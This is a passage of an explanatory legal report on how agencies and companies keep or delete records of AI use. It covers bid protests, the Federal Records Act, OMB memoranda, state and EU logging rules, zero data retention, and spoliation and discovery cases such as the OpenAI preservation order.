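The quoted phrase does not rule out AI-drafted findings, because an evaluator who asks a model to draft every finding is still human. Salient could have asked which tools the evaluators had used and what they had done with the results. Burr & Forman suggests that Salient dropped the point because it had no information to support it. Salient also had little to gain, because its price was about $78 million higher than Omni's and GAO concluded that even the highest ratings would not have given it a substantial chance of winning.

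Timm wrote in *Disclosure for thee but not for me* (July 2026) that no protest about an agency's use of AI had yet reached a decision on the merits.

### Why suspicion is not enough

Salient's problem results from GAO's procedure. GAO expects credible allegations supported by evidence and will dismiss a claim based on suspicion. But the agency only has to include documents in its report that are relevant to the arguments in the case. A bidder may therefore need evidence of AI use before it can obtain the notes, prompts or drafts that would provide that evidence.

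Protesting on a guess that AI was used may also become more expensive. The 2026 defence act includes a "loser pays" provision that penalises some companies whose protests at GAO fail, according to Washington Technology's *Bid protest system working as intended, GAO data shows* (2025).

A losing bidder can begin its protest with an ordinary mistake that the debriefing reveals, such as a weakness that the proposal contradicts. Once the agency's report arrives, the bidder's lawyers can look for signs of AI and add new arguments. TRAX added arguments when it commented on the Army's report, though the published decision doesn't indicate that any of them concerned AI.

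National Law Review's *Shadow AI in Government Contract Proposal Evaluations* (2026) lists signs that an evaluator used AI, including repetitive wording, concepts that appear nowhere in the proposal, and fragments of a prompt left in the evaluator's notes. A leftover prompt would be strong evidence. The other signs are much weaker, because officials already copied stock phrases and misread proposals before they had chatbots.

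### Winning without proving AI use

In January 2026, two protesters won at GAO over the kind of mistake people now associate with AI, though AI does not appear in the decision. The Defense Intelligence Agency had awarded General Dynamics Information Technology (GDIT) an $815 million order for intelligence analysis. The agency had recorded the bidders' oral presentations.

The evaluators marked down one bidder, SOS International, for citing a network called CENTRIXS in its answer to a question about video systems, believing the company meant a version that had been out of service for more than eight years. GAO listened to the recording of that answer and found no reference to the network (*Amentum Technology Inc.; SOS International LLC*, 2026). The company had mentioned CENTRIXS once, in reply to another question. The evaluators had also faulted Amentum for failing to mention "upskilling"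 the existing workforce in its training plans, but Amentum had used that word in the recording.

GAO recommended a new evaluation and payment of both companies' protest costs. It warned that an agency without documents to support its findings "bears the risk that its determinations will be considered unsupported". SOS International only had to show that the agency could not support the false finding, not explain how it had arisen.

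This protest ended differently from TRAX's mainly because of what the selecting officials had written. The official in the intelligence case had cited the supposed reference to CENTRIXS as a reason to doubt SOS International, which had the same overall rating as GDIT. GAO could not tell who would have won without the mistake, and it resolves such doubts in the protester's favor. In the TRAX case, the official had left the mistaken weakness out of his reasoning. An AI error can therefore appear in the evaluators' papers, and perhaps lower a rating, without giving the losing bidder a winning argument.

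A bidder can also win because the agency gave no proper reasons. On 9 January 2026, in *Eleit Technology v. United States*, the Court of Federal Claims blocked an Army order. *COFC Reminds Army to Sufficiently Document its Technical Evaluation* (Perry, 2026) reports that the evaluators' worksheets mostly repeated the official definition of an "Acceptable" rating and stated that the proposals met the requirements, without identifying anything in either proposal that had earned the rating. The Army also did not record whether it had applied its own rule that a bidder's past experience must be less than five years old.

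The Army had used a streamlined purchasing procedure with lighter paperwork, but the court still required a rational connection between each proposal and its rating. This rule helps a bidder who suspects AI, because if an evaluator copies a model's rating into a worksheet and gives no reasons, the court can reject the evaluation without asking about the model.

But an evaluator can ask a language model to justify any rating and get a fluent paragraph in seconds, so worksheets as bare as Eleit's may become less common. Protesters will then depend more on comparing the stated reasons with the proposals, as GAO did with the recordings. That comparison can catch an invented reference or a missed passage, but it is much less likely to reveal that a model consistently prefers one style of writing, because each finding might look reasonable on its own.

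### Whose judgment was it?

The official who selects the winning proposal is called the source selection authority (SSA). Section 15.308 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation lets the SSA use reports and analyses prepared by others, but "the source selection decision shall represent the SSA's independent judgment", and the SSA must document the reasons for the choice. According to an article in the Yale Journal on Regulation, this rule assumes genuine deliberation that a reviewing court can find in the record. Bid protest decisions also require agencies to do more than "parrot back" the strengths and weaknesses of the competing proposals.

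The rule does not forbid evaluators to use AI. An official could read an AI-written summary, check it against the proposals, disagree with parts of it and still exercise independent judgment. The protester's best evidence would be a decision that repeated the tool's text unchanged, much as Justin Fox pasted ChatGPT's answers into his spreadsheet of humanities grants. But the protester would need the tool's output to show that the text matched.

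The rule also applies only to negotiated procurements, such as the White Sands contract. The agencies in the other three cases used different procedures, so those bidders could not have relied on section 15.308 directly.

### What agencies disclose

Agencies could save bidders much of this guesswork by announcing when they use AI. The Defense Department has mentioned AI assistance in several recent invitations to bid, according to Washington Technology. White House rules require extra safeguards for AI uses that agencies classify as "high-impact", and Timm argues that tools for evaluating bids belong in that category. He told reporters that few civilian agencies report the tools that way, which means the others either have not adopted the minimum safeguards or have not disclosed them.

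Timm represents contractors in protests, so he has an interest in more disclosure, but his complaint is fair. A bidder who knows which tool an agency used can ask for that tool's output by name. But better reporting by civilian agencies would not have helped TRAX or Salient, because both were bidding for defence work.

Disclosure is also of limited use if nobody keeps the AI's output. US Special Operations Command told bidders for one contract that it might use AI to summarise proposals, check compliance and highlight possible strengths, weaknesses and risks. It promised that government staff would make every final judgment. Burr & Forman found that the notice also called the tool "an output-only system" and said "Any generated report data is not saved." A losing bidder could cite the notice as evidence that evaluators may have used AI on its proposal. To learn what the tool had produced,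 its lawyers would have to rely on whatever the evaluators had copied into their notes or could still remember.

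## Which rules require records of AI use to be kept?

US Special Operations Command may have been within its rights when it told bidders that it would not save its AI tool's reports. Federal agencies must document their decisions, but a model's output counts as a record only in some circumstances, and an agency can often delete it soon afterwards. No general US law requires companies to log their AI use. A few states and the European Union have narrower rules, several of which have not yet taken effect.

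### When is a federal official's prompt a record?

The Federal Records Act requires agencies to "make and preserve records containing adequate and proper documentation" of their decisions. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (Fischer, 2026) explains how this requirement applies to prompts, outputs and logs. Fischer, the government's acting chief records officer, sent it to agencies on 21 August.

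To decide whether AI material is a record, the agency has to look at what happened to it afterwards, including whether an official relied on it in a decision, shared it with colleagues or saved it in an agency system, because using a model does not create a record by itself. A saved prompt is probably a record if an official circulated it or used it for official purposes. A chatbot's answers to an employee's early questions for a white paper are probably not records if the employee changes topic and never uses them.

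Whether a conversation is a record also depends on where it is stored. When a platform such as ChatGPT or Claude "passively" retains a conversation, the agency has not necessarily received it. The agency has received it if someone downloads the conversation, or otherwise captures it in an agency system, and uses it for official purposes. By this test, Justin Fox's spreadsheet of humanities grants would probably have been a record, because he copied ChatGPT's answers into it and officials used it to cancel grants, but the original conversation might not have been.

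The guidance doesn't make clear whether an AI answer is a record if an official reads it on screen and relies on it but never saves it. Reliance counts in favour of treating it as a record, but the National Archives' examples of likely records are outputs that someone has "captured and saved". Agencies could therefore conclude that staff must save any answer they rely on or, less cautiously, that they have no duty to keep unsaved answers. *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances* (Ramzanali and Mullins, 2026) argues that agencies that fail to create records of their AI interactions effectively insulate their decisions from oversight. This objection is strong when the decision affects a particular person but weaker for preliminary research, since few people would want the government to archive every casual question.

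An audit trail, a log of everything employees typed and received, may hold the most complete evidence. An agency can keep such a log without it becoming a federal record, but any part the agency extracts to investigate an employee for misusing resources does become one. A person who loses a grant or a benefit cannot turn any of the log into a record just by complaining, although a lawsuit would create a separate duty to preserve evidence.

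### How soon can the agency delete it?

An agency may destroy federal records only under a schedule that the National Archives has approved. Many AI records will fall under one of two schedules with short retention periods. A "transitory" record is one the agency needs for less than 180 days and not for legal or financial obligations. The agency can delete it once it is no longer useful. An "intermediary" record is one used to create a later record, and the agency can delete it as soon as the later one exists. Otherwise, the retention period depends on the final document, so an email written with AI follows the schedule for emails.

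The intermediary schedule could allow agencies to destroy a great deal of evidence. Suppose an official pastes a grant application into a model, asks for a draft refusal, edits the draft and signs it. Both the prompt and the AI draft were used to produce the signed letter, so the agency could plausibly delete them the same day, even though the applicant would generally have six years to sue. California's law on police reports, by contrast, requires departments to keep the first AI draft for as long as the final report.

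Agencies can choose to keep more. The National Archives suggests that staff who answer public-records requests might have to save the prompts they used to search for documents, because the agency may later need to prove to a court how it searched. An agency could give a similar reason for keeping the prompts it used when refusing grants, but the guidance leaves that judgement to the agency.

Someone affected by a decision can request records under the Freedom of Information Act, subject to exemptions such as the one for internal deliberation, but has little recourse if the records are gone. In *Kissinger v. Reporters Committee* (1980), the Supreme Court held that private citizens cannot sue under the Federal Records Act to recover records that an official has wrongly removed.

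State law can be stricter. North Carolina's retention requirements apply to prompts and AI-generated records, and officials can destroy public records only when a records schedule allows it, according to the UNC School of Government's *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Public Records Act*. Confidentiality laws still limit what the public can see, including in social services files.

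### High-impact systems and their vendors

The White House budget office, OMB, adds requirements for "high-impact" AI. Under its April 2025 memorandum M-25-21, a use is high-impact if the model's output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. A use can qualify even if a human oversees the decision. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document minimum safeguards for these uses, and must stop any use that doesn't comply. The safeguards include human oversight and remedies or appeals for the people affected, according to National Law Review.

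Some of the resulting documents are public. Most agencies must publish a list of their AI uses at least once a year. They must also publish summaries of any waivers and of any decision that a use presumed to be high-impact is not high-impact. A person who finds a tool on the list can name it in a records request or a complaint. But these documents describe systems, so they won't show what a model returned about her.

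The exceptions are large. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not have to publish a list, so the requirement would not have helped the bidders at White Sands. Agencies can skip the safeguards for small, short pilots, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard that would be an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations.

Agencies also have some freedom to decide what counts as high-impact. In August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that AI used to support the evaluation of job applicants is probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). Such a tool may only support a human decision, but UnitedHealth says the same about nH Predict, and a court needed the company's internal records to test that claim. The classification also affects what the public can see, because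 OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires agencies to report each high-impact use individually.

A second memorandum, M-26-04, covers what agencies must obtain from companies that sell them large language models. Its main purpose is to enforce an executive order against ideological bias in these models. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies to request four things from each vendor:

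- its policy on acceptable use
- summary documents on the model, the system or the data, which often cover training, known risks and test scores
- guides for users
- a way for users to report biased outputs

If the planned use warrants it, an agency can also ask for the system instructions, the results of bias tests, and any changes a reseller made to the model. Companies often don't keep old versions of system instructions, so a challenger in a later dispute could use a dated copy in the contract file to learn how the vendor had told the model to behave.

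The memorandum does not require anyone to log prompts or outputs, and agencies should avoid demanding a model's weights (the numbers it has learned) where practicable. It also does not cover AI that a contractor chooses to use incidentally while performing a contract. It expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it. The public has no special right to the vendor's documents. Anyone can request them under the Freedom of Information Act, but the vendor may object that they contain trade secrets.

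### What must private companies keep?

Some older rules cover AI records without mentioning AI. Federal regulations require private employers to keep hiring records for one year from the date of the record or the hiring decision, whichever is later. A rejected applicant normally has 180 or 300 days to file a federal discrimination charge, so the records should outlast the deadline. Medicare Advantage insurers must keep books and records for ten years so that the government can audit them and judge whether the care was appropriate. Minnesota allows only six years for a contract claim like the one against UnitedHealth, so the Medicare retention period is longer. But the Medicare rule doesn't mention predictive model outputs, so an insurer could argue that a discharge estimate falls outside it.

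California's employment rules are the clearest American example of a retention duty written for AI. Since 1 October 2025, employers have had to keep "automated-decision system data" for four years, twice the previous period for employment records. This data includes the system's inputs and outputs, and any data used to customise it for the employer. The definition of a system includes even a program that only "facilitates" a human decision about hiring, pay or promotion.

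Californians generally have three years to file a discrimination complaint with the state's civil rights agency, so the data should still exist even if a complaint is filed on the last day. The rule applies to records an employer makes or keeps, so it does not clearly require an employer to create a log that its software never produced. It also gives rejected applicants no right to see the data on request, so they would usually need to file a complaint or sue.

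From 1 January 2027, California's privacy rules require a business that uses automated decision-making technology for significant decisions about jobs, housing, lending, education or healthcare to explain, when a person asks, how the technology works and how the business used its output for that person. The business can hardly do this unless it has kept the output. The rules require it to keep records of people's requests for two years and its privacy risk assessments for at least five, but set no period for keeping logs of individual decisions.

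These privacy rules apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces a human decision-maker. If a trained employee reviews the output and other relevant information, and has authority to change the result, the business does not have to explain anything. Medical information covered by federal health privacy law is also exempt, so the rules do not help most patients in a dispute with an insurer.

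Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, delayed it, and in May 2026 replaced it with a narrower one that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new law requires companies that develop or use automated technology for important decisions, such as those on jobs, loans and insurance, to keep records of their compliance for at least three years. A person who receives an unfavourable decision is entitled to a plain-language account of the technology's role. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, so that person cannot sue a company for failing to keep its records.

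New York City's law on hiring tools, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires an independent audit for race and sex bias every year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and keep it posted for at least six months after it last uses the tool. Candidates can ask what kind of data the tool collects, where it comes from and how long the employer keeps it, but the law sets no minimum period for keeping the scores themselves. Enforcement has also been weak. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that city officials had found one violation in a review of 32 companies, while his own auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

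State rules may not last, because the Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026) set up a team to challenge state AI laws in court. The department has already moved to intervene in litigation over Colorado's regulation of algorithmic decisions, according to *No Single AI Rulebook but Plenty of Investigators*, a guide by the law firm Holtzman Vogel.

### Does Europe's six months outlast the time to sue?

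The EU's AI Act comes closest to a general logging law. Article 12 requires "high-risk" systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that companies and regulators can spot dangers and monitor how the systems work. The high-risk list includes many uses in recruitment, public benefits, credit, health insurance and policing. Under Article 19 the provider, usually the system's developer, must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Article 26 puts the same duty on the organisation that uses the system.

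For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, the Act requires the log to include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. The Act does not specify in general what each log entry must contain, so a log for a recruitment tool could comply with much less detail.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by those dates will mostly be exempt until their makers significantly change the design.

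Whether six months is long enough depends on the country and the claim. A job applicant in Germany normally has two months to demand compensation for discrimination and three more to go to court, so the logs could still exist, but only barely. In France, the limit for a discrimination claim at work is five years, and an employer that kept logs only for the minimum period could have deleted them a tenth of the way through that time. Six months would also be too short for the American patient who received her denial in March, went through two appeals and found a lawyer in September, because the logs would be deleted at about the time she first met the lawyer.

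Six months is only a minimum, and organisations must keep logs for longer if the system's purpose requires it. A regulator could reasonably expect an organisation to keep a recruitment tool's logs for as long as applicants can sue. But European data protection law forbids organisations from keeping personal data for longer than they need it, so a company that deletes its logs after six months can present this as good privacy practice.

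The AI Act gives the affected person no right to the logs, but Article 86 gives her a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on her. This right covers most of the listed high-risk uses, so it probably has little practical value until December 2027. Article 86 sets no deadline for asking, and an organisation that gets a request in the seventh month may have to write its explanation without the log. European data protection law gives people separate rights of access.

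### Why companies choose zero data retention

Zero data retention is an arrangement in which an AI provider stores no prompts or outputs, but *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a guide by the consultancy Convective, says the term covers several promises with different conditions. OpenAI formalised such an arrangement for its most advanced models on 19 August 2026. Under its ordinary terms for software developers, it has kept prompts and outputs for up to 30 days to look for abuse.

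Companies have good reasons to want AI providers not to store their data. An insurer that sends medical records to a model creates a second copy of very sensitive data, which thieves could steal if the provider stores it. Privacy laws also discourage unnecessary copies. Storage is cheap, but in a lawsuit somebody has to search the stored material. UnitedHealth had to review tens of thousands of documents even without a full archive of employees' chats.

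The other reason is legal exposure. Tsao (2026), in *The Discoverability of Artificial Intelligence Prompts*, warns companies that courts could make them disclose their employees' prompts and the resulting outputs. Cox and Dabdoub (2026), in *Your AI Prompts Aren’t ‘Thinking.’*, describe one court's ruling that a party planning to use an AI-driven investigation as evidence must hand over all the prompts and outputs behind it, including the unsuccessful attempts. The judge reasoned that a party supplying "the numerator" must let its opponent discover "the denominator". A lawyer could easily conclude from such rulings that it is safest not to keep prompts.

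An insurer can ask its AI provider to store nothing and still save each prompt and answer in the patient's file, which it has to protect anyway. This solves most of the privacy and security problem while preserving the evidence, so it doesn't help a company whose real concern is discovery. If a company keeps no internal log, that is therefore a better sign of its motives than a no-storage contract with its provider.

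### What prosecutors will ask

The US Justice Department has told its prosecutors to look at these choices. On 3 December 2026, Attorney General Todd Blanche issued a memorandum on how to judge a company's efforts to comply with the law when it uses AI. The department said the guidance is meant to make its assessments more predictable (Department of Justice, 2026). The memorandum uses the term "Super Intelligence" because a September executive order directed agencies to use it in place of "Artificial Intelligence", but the definition covers many ordinary business tools.

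Prosecutors are to ask whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what the AI did and what people did with it, including their instructions to it and any warnings. *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026) reports that Blanche gave zero data retention as an example of a choice to examine. Prosecutors should consider whether that choice was reasonable given the risks of the use, and whether the company kept other evidence. They may also ask whether independent staff could reconstruct an AI agent's actions across several systems and outside companies, and whether the company could preserve evidence once an investigation began.

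That is a demanding standard for a company that uses AI agents. If an agent reads a contract in one company's software, sends an email through another's and places an order through a third's, the company needs matching records from all three. It could not establish who authorised the order from a log of the model's final answer.

The memorandum "creates no new legal obligations" and requires no particular recordkeeping procedure, according to the text quoted in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026). But the Justice Department already considers a company's compliance programme when it decides whether to bring charges. Poor records could now count against that programme, though they would not normally prove a crime. Robinson notes that prosecutors may find a company's controls deficient without establishing criminal intent, and may still give credit to a sensible programme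 that failed to prevent misconduct.

A patient cannot enforce any of this, and a wrongly refused nursing stay will rarely interest a federal prosecutor. But the memorandum also mentions civil cases under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money from companies that defraud it. Medicare insurers and government contractors are frequent targets of that Act. If worry about the Justice Department leads them to keep better records, those records will also exist when a patient's lawyer or a losing bidder asks for them.

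It is too early to know whether they will. Robinson lists other open questions, including whether the department's task force will revise the guidance and how prosecutors will treat retention choices that companies make because of privacy laws.

### The employee with a chatbot

Most rules on AI records assume that an organisation has chosen a system for a known purpose, but employees often use a general chatbot instead. For example, a nurse at an insurer might paste a patient's notes into a chatbot, ask whether the patient seems ready to go home, and then write her own recommendation. The chatbot's answer may have determined that recommendation, but the patient's file would not show that she used one.

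Few of the AI-specific rules would clearly require anyone to keep that exchange. California's privacy rules would not apply, because the nurse made the recommendation herself and federal law already covers the medical data. New York City's law covers only tools whose score, classification or recommendation carries great weight in a hiring or promotion decision. If the nurse worked for a federal agency, the chat might never become a record, and OMB's safeguards would apply only if the agency treated her use of AI as high-impact.

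California's employment rules are the most likely to cover the equivalent case in hiring. A manager who asks a chatbot to compare two applicants is using a program that facilitates a decision, so the employer should keep the exchange for four years. But the employer may not know the exchange exists. If the manager used a personal account, the only copy stays in that account until the manager deletes it. If the company has arranged zero data retention for its approved chatbot, an unapproved personal one could preserve evidence for longer.

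Under Article 25 of the AI Act, an organisation that uses a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose, such as ranking job applicants, can take on a provider's legal duties, including logging. This gives companies a strong incentive to forbid such uses. It is less clear what happens when one employee does this briefly without permission, and a regulator would have to discover the use before it could act.

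A rule that applied to the decision and not the system would close most of this gap. It could require whoever signs a refusal to save any AI output they relied on, whichever tool it came from. The Federal Records Act could support such a rule for agencies, since reliance is already one of the factors in the guidance. The rule would still depend on employees to report their own chatbot use, and those with something to hide would be the least likely to report it.

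### The rules compared

| Rule | Who must keep what | For how long | From when | Can an affected person get it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Records Act | Federal agencies: prompts, outputs and logs that count as records | Sometimes only until the final document exists; otherwise as long as that type of document | In force; AI guidance dates from 21 August 2026 | By public-records request, with exemptions |
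| M-25-21 | Federal agencies: evidence of safeguards for high-impact AI, and a list of AI uses | List updated at least yearly | Safeguards due by 3 April 2026 | The list and summaries of waivers are public |
| M-26-04 | Federal agencies: vendors' documents on language models | No set period; memorandum expires in December 2027 | Purchases begun after 11 December 2025 | Only by public-records request |
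| California employment rules | Employers: data used in or produced by automated decision systems | Four years | 1 October 2025 | Usually only through a complaint or lawsuit |
| California privacy rules | Covered businesses: risk assessments and records of people's requests | At least five years for assessments; two for requests | Automated-decision duties start 1 January 2027 | An explanation on request, unless a human had real control |
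| Colorado's AI law | Developers and users: records of compliance | At least three years | 1 January 2027 | An account of the technology's role after an unfavourable decision |
| New York City hiring law | Employers: a published summary of the bias audit | Six months after last use of the tool | Enforced since July 2023 | The summary is public; scores are not |
| EU AI Act | Providers and users of high-risk systems: automatic logs | At least six months | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | An explanation of the decision, but not the logs |
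| Justice Department memorandum | Nobody; prosecutors consider whether records are adequate | No set period | 3 December 2026 | No |

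## Who loses when the record is missing?

If an insurer kept no record of what its model returned, a patient who sues will usually lose any argument that depended on that record. In an American civil case, the plaintiff must normally prove each part of her claim, so gaps in the evidence count against her, even when only the defendant could have filled them.

The Supreme Court applied this default in *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005), in which parents challenged a school district's plan for educating their disabled son. They argued that the district should have to justify the plan because it had more expertise and most of the information. The Court left the burden on whoever asks for the hearing, usually the parents. It reasoned that Congress had already addressed the imbalance by letting parents see the school's records and get an independent evaluation, though this remedy works only if the school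 has kept useful records.

Government agencies can be in a weaker position, because they must often give reasons that a court can check. The Army lost the Eleit case because it did not give such reasons.

The prosecution must prove guilt in a criminal trial, but lost evidence can still hurt the defendant. In *Arizona v. Youngblood* (1988), police had failed to refrigerate a victim's clothing, which limited what experts could learn from the stains on it. The Supreme Court held that losing potentially useful evidence violates due process only if the police acted in bad faith. DNA tests cleared Larry Youngblood in 2000. If police saved no candidate list from a facial recognition search, the defendant would probably have to prove bad faith too.

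### How Rule 37(e) works

Spoliation is the loss or destruction of evidence that a party had a duty to preserve. Since December 2015, Rule 37(e) has governed the penalties for losing electronic evidence in federal civil cases. A judge can penalise a party under the rule only after finding that it should have preserved the evidence for litigation, that it failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and that the lost evidence cannot be restored or replaced.

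The duty to preserve records comes from earlier court decisions, not from the rule itself, as Grimm (2015) explained for the Federal Judicial Center. It begins once a party should reasonably expect a lawsuit. A lawyer's letter threatening to sue is a clear sign, but a routine insurance appeal may not be. According to the drafters' official notes, a company that broke a separate legal obligation to keep a record did not necessarily owe its opponent in the lawsuit a duty to keep it.

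The drafters also did not expect perfection, according to JD Supra, a legal news service. An insurer that promptly tells its vendor to stop deleting logs has probably taken reasonable steps, even if the vendor's server then fails.

Whether a lost record can be replaced is the hardest of these questions for AI records. A doctor's email that copied the model's estimate would be a good substitute for the log. Rerunning the model would be a poor substitute unless the vendor still has the same version and the insurer still has the same inputs. Even then, a language model can give a different answer to the same prompt.

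If the judge makes all three findings, the penalty depends on the harm and on the party's state of mind:

| What the judge finds | What the judge may do |
|---|---|
| Neither prejudice to the other side nor intent to deprive it of the evidence | Nothing under Rule 37(e) |
| Prejudice, meaning that the loss harmed the other side's case | Order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice", such as letting the jury hear about the deletion or barring related evidence |
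| Intent to deprive the other side of the evidence | Presume that it was unfavourable, tell the jury that it may or must do so, dismiss the case or enter a default judgment |

The rule doesn't assign the burden of proving prejudice to either side. That flexibility matters to someone who has never seen the log, because she can hardly say what was in it.

An adverse inference is a finding or jury instruction that missing evidence would have hurt the party that lost it. *Rule 37(e)* (2015), an article in the law journal Judicature, lists four federal appeals courts that had allowed one for negligence, and a fifth that had done so at least once. Federal Rule 37(e), as amended in 2015, ended that for electronic records but did not change the law on physical evidence. In some federal courts, a company could therefore face a harsher penalty for carelessly losing a printout of a model's answer than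 for carelessly deleting the file. State courts have their own rules, and New York's still allow an adverse inference for negligence.

Intent is difficult but not impossible to prove. In *Epic Games v. Google*, a competition case, Google had let employees' chats disappear after 24 hours unless employees turned on the history setting, and it continued to do so during the litigation. Some employees had suggested keeping history off for sensitive subjects. Judge James Donato found that Google had meant to keep the chats out of the litigation, and he told the jury it could infer that the missing chats were unfavourable to Google. In December 2023 the jury found for Epic. The humanities scholars could not prove that the Signal messages were deleted with such intent.

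### Three missing logs

Suppose an insurer ends a patient's nursing care on 1 March after a model predicts that she will have recovered by then. The model's vendor normally deletes its logs after 30 days.

In one version, the patient's lawyer writes on 10 March, threatening to sue. Nobody at the insurer tells the vendor to keep the log, and it is deleted on 31 March. The insurer had a duty to preserve the log and could have done so with an email. If no other copy exists, the judge can let the jury hear about the loss and stop the insurer from claiming that the estimate supported its decision. The judge cannot tell the jury to assume the log was unfavorable to the insurer, because nobody meant to destroy evidence. If a manager is found to have written "let it run out", the judge could go as far as entering judgment for the patient.

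In another version, the vendor deletes the log on 31 March and the patient first complains in September. The rule does not cover information lost before the duty to preserve it began, according to the law firm Ward and Smith, which cites the drafters' notes. The patient's best reply is that the insurer should have expected a lawsuit by March. If the insurer was then defending a class action over the same model, and she belonged to the proposed class, a judge might well agree.

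Now suppose the insurer's software showed the estimate on a screen and saved nothing, under a zero data retention contract with the vendor. Even a letter from the patient's lawyer the day before the decision might have made no difference. Rule 37(e) penalises the loss of stored information, and the insurer can say it never had a log to lose. An insurer that keeps logs and deletes them carelessly risks a penalty that an insurer with no logs avoids.

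A court can sometimes order a company to start keeping a log. In *Columbia Pictures v. Bunnell* (2007), film studios sued TorrentSpy, a file-search site whose servers handled details of visitors' requests in temporary memory without saving them. A magistrate judge held that this data counted as stored information and ordered the site to begin preserving it, but she refused to penalise the site for not doing so earlier. A similar order against the insurer would cover future patients but could not recover the estimate from 1 March.

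### The order to keep deleted ChatGPT conversations

The largest known order of this kind concerned ChatGPT. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, alleging that the company had used its articles without permission to train AI models. The Times and other news publishers wanted users' conversations as evidence of how ChatGPT reproduced their work, but OpenAI normally erased conversations within 30 days of users deleting them.

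Magistrate Judge Ona Wang at first refused to order "wholesale preservation" of OpenAI's output logs (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*). On 13 May 2025, she ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete. She did so because OpenAI had still not said whether it would preserve the data without an order, and because the publishers' latest letter suggested that the volume of deleted conversations was significant (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025, a blog on AI copyright cases).

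The order preserved ordinary people's private conversations with ChatGPT, including those they had asked OpenAI to delete and even those that privacy laws might have required it to delete. According to OpenAI, the order did not affect business customers who had arranged for zero data retention, so their exchanges were not preserved.

OpenAI called the order "sweeping" and "invasive". Wang replied that users' data would not become public and that the order was "not forever", according to Bloomberg's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025). Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 26 June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reported that he thought it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete conversations because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. People also delete conversations about their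 health or their marriages, so this was a weak reason to keep everyone's. The better reason was that nobody could test the publishers' theory if the evidence kept being deleted.

The two sides agreed to end OpenAI's continuing duty to preserve records as of 26 September 2025, with some exceptions, but OpenAI had to keep what it had already set aside (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *In re Open AI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (2025)).

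By then the parties were arguing over a sample. The publishers had asked for 120 million conversations, and OpenAI had offered 20 million. OpenAI later proposed to search those 20 million and hand over only the relevant ones, arguing that almost none were related to the case. In November 2025 Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million after removing identifying details, and Stein upheld that order in January 2026. Both judges considered the privacy protections adequate, since the sample was a tiny part of the tens of billions of conversations OpenAI held and a protective order would limit how the sample could be used.

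The sample covered December 2022 to November 2024, so it came from conversations OpenAI had retained in the ordinary course of business, not from those kept under the preservation order. A patient would need far less, perhaps one prompt and one answer about herself, and such a request would raise few of the same privacy objections. But Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights* (2025) warned companies about the "risk of expansive preservation demands", which gives them another reason to choose zero data retention.

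### An expert with no complete set of prompts

In November 2026 a federal judge in Connecticut had to decide what a party owes its opponent when it has not kept all its AI prompts. The Conservation Law Foundation, an environmental group, is suing Shell companies, alleging that they failed to prepare a fuel terminal in New Haven for climate change. The foundation's expert witness, the historian of science Naomi Oreskes, testified that she had used AI "as a sieve". Her research assistant, Alexander Kaurov, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to select relevant documents for her to read from those the companies had produced.

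Shell asked the Conservation Law Foundation for the prompts, and the foundation answered that it had stored no "experimental prompts" (Minerva26, *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures*, 2026). Kaurov declared that he had worked interactively with prompts and outputs and had not kept a complete log of them (The Initial Report, *When an Expert Team Used AI to Search Case Documents*, 2026). In December 2025 the companies asked the court to order production or else to sanction the foundation for failing to preserve evidence (Climate Litigation Database, *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell Oil Co*).

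Magistrate Judge Thomas Farrish ordered disclosure on 18 May 2026. He held that an expert's method is open to discovery and that choosing the documents was part of Oreskes's method. The two sides had agreed not to seek each other's "expert notes, drafts, or communications", but Farrish did not think that agreement clearly covered prompts.

The foundation also argued that it had nothing left to produce, because Oreskes had used "search terms" and not prompts. A party's good-faith statement that a record does not exist normally ends the matter. But an opponent with solid evidence for doubting the statement can still challenge it, and the companies had such evidence because Kaurov's own declaration mentioned prompts. Farrish required a diligent search and a signed answer, and he warned that sanctions could follow if the answer proved untrue, according to Reason's *AI Prompts Used by Expert Are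 Subject to Compelled Discovery*.

The foundation objected that the order required material that did not exist, and in June the district judge, Vernon Oliver, suspended the order while he considered the objection (E&E News' *Climate lawsuit hints at how courts may treat AI*). In November he upheld the order in full and gave the foundation until 18 December to comply (*Conservation Law Foundation v. Equilon Enterprises*, docket entry 1032; Equilon is one of the Shell companies).

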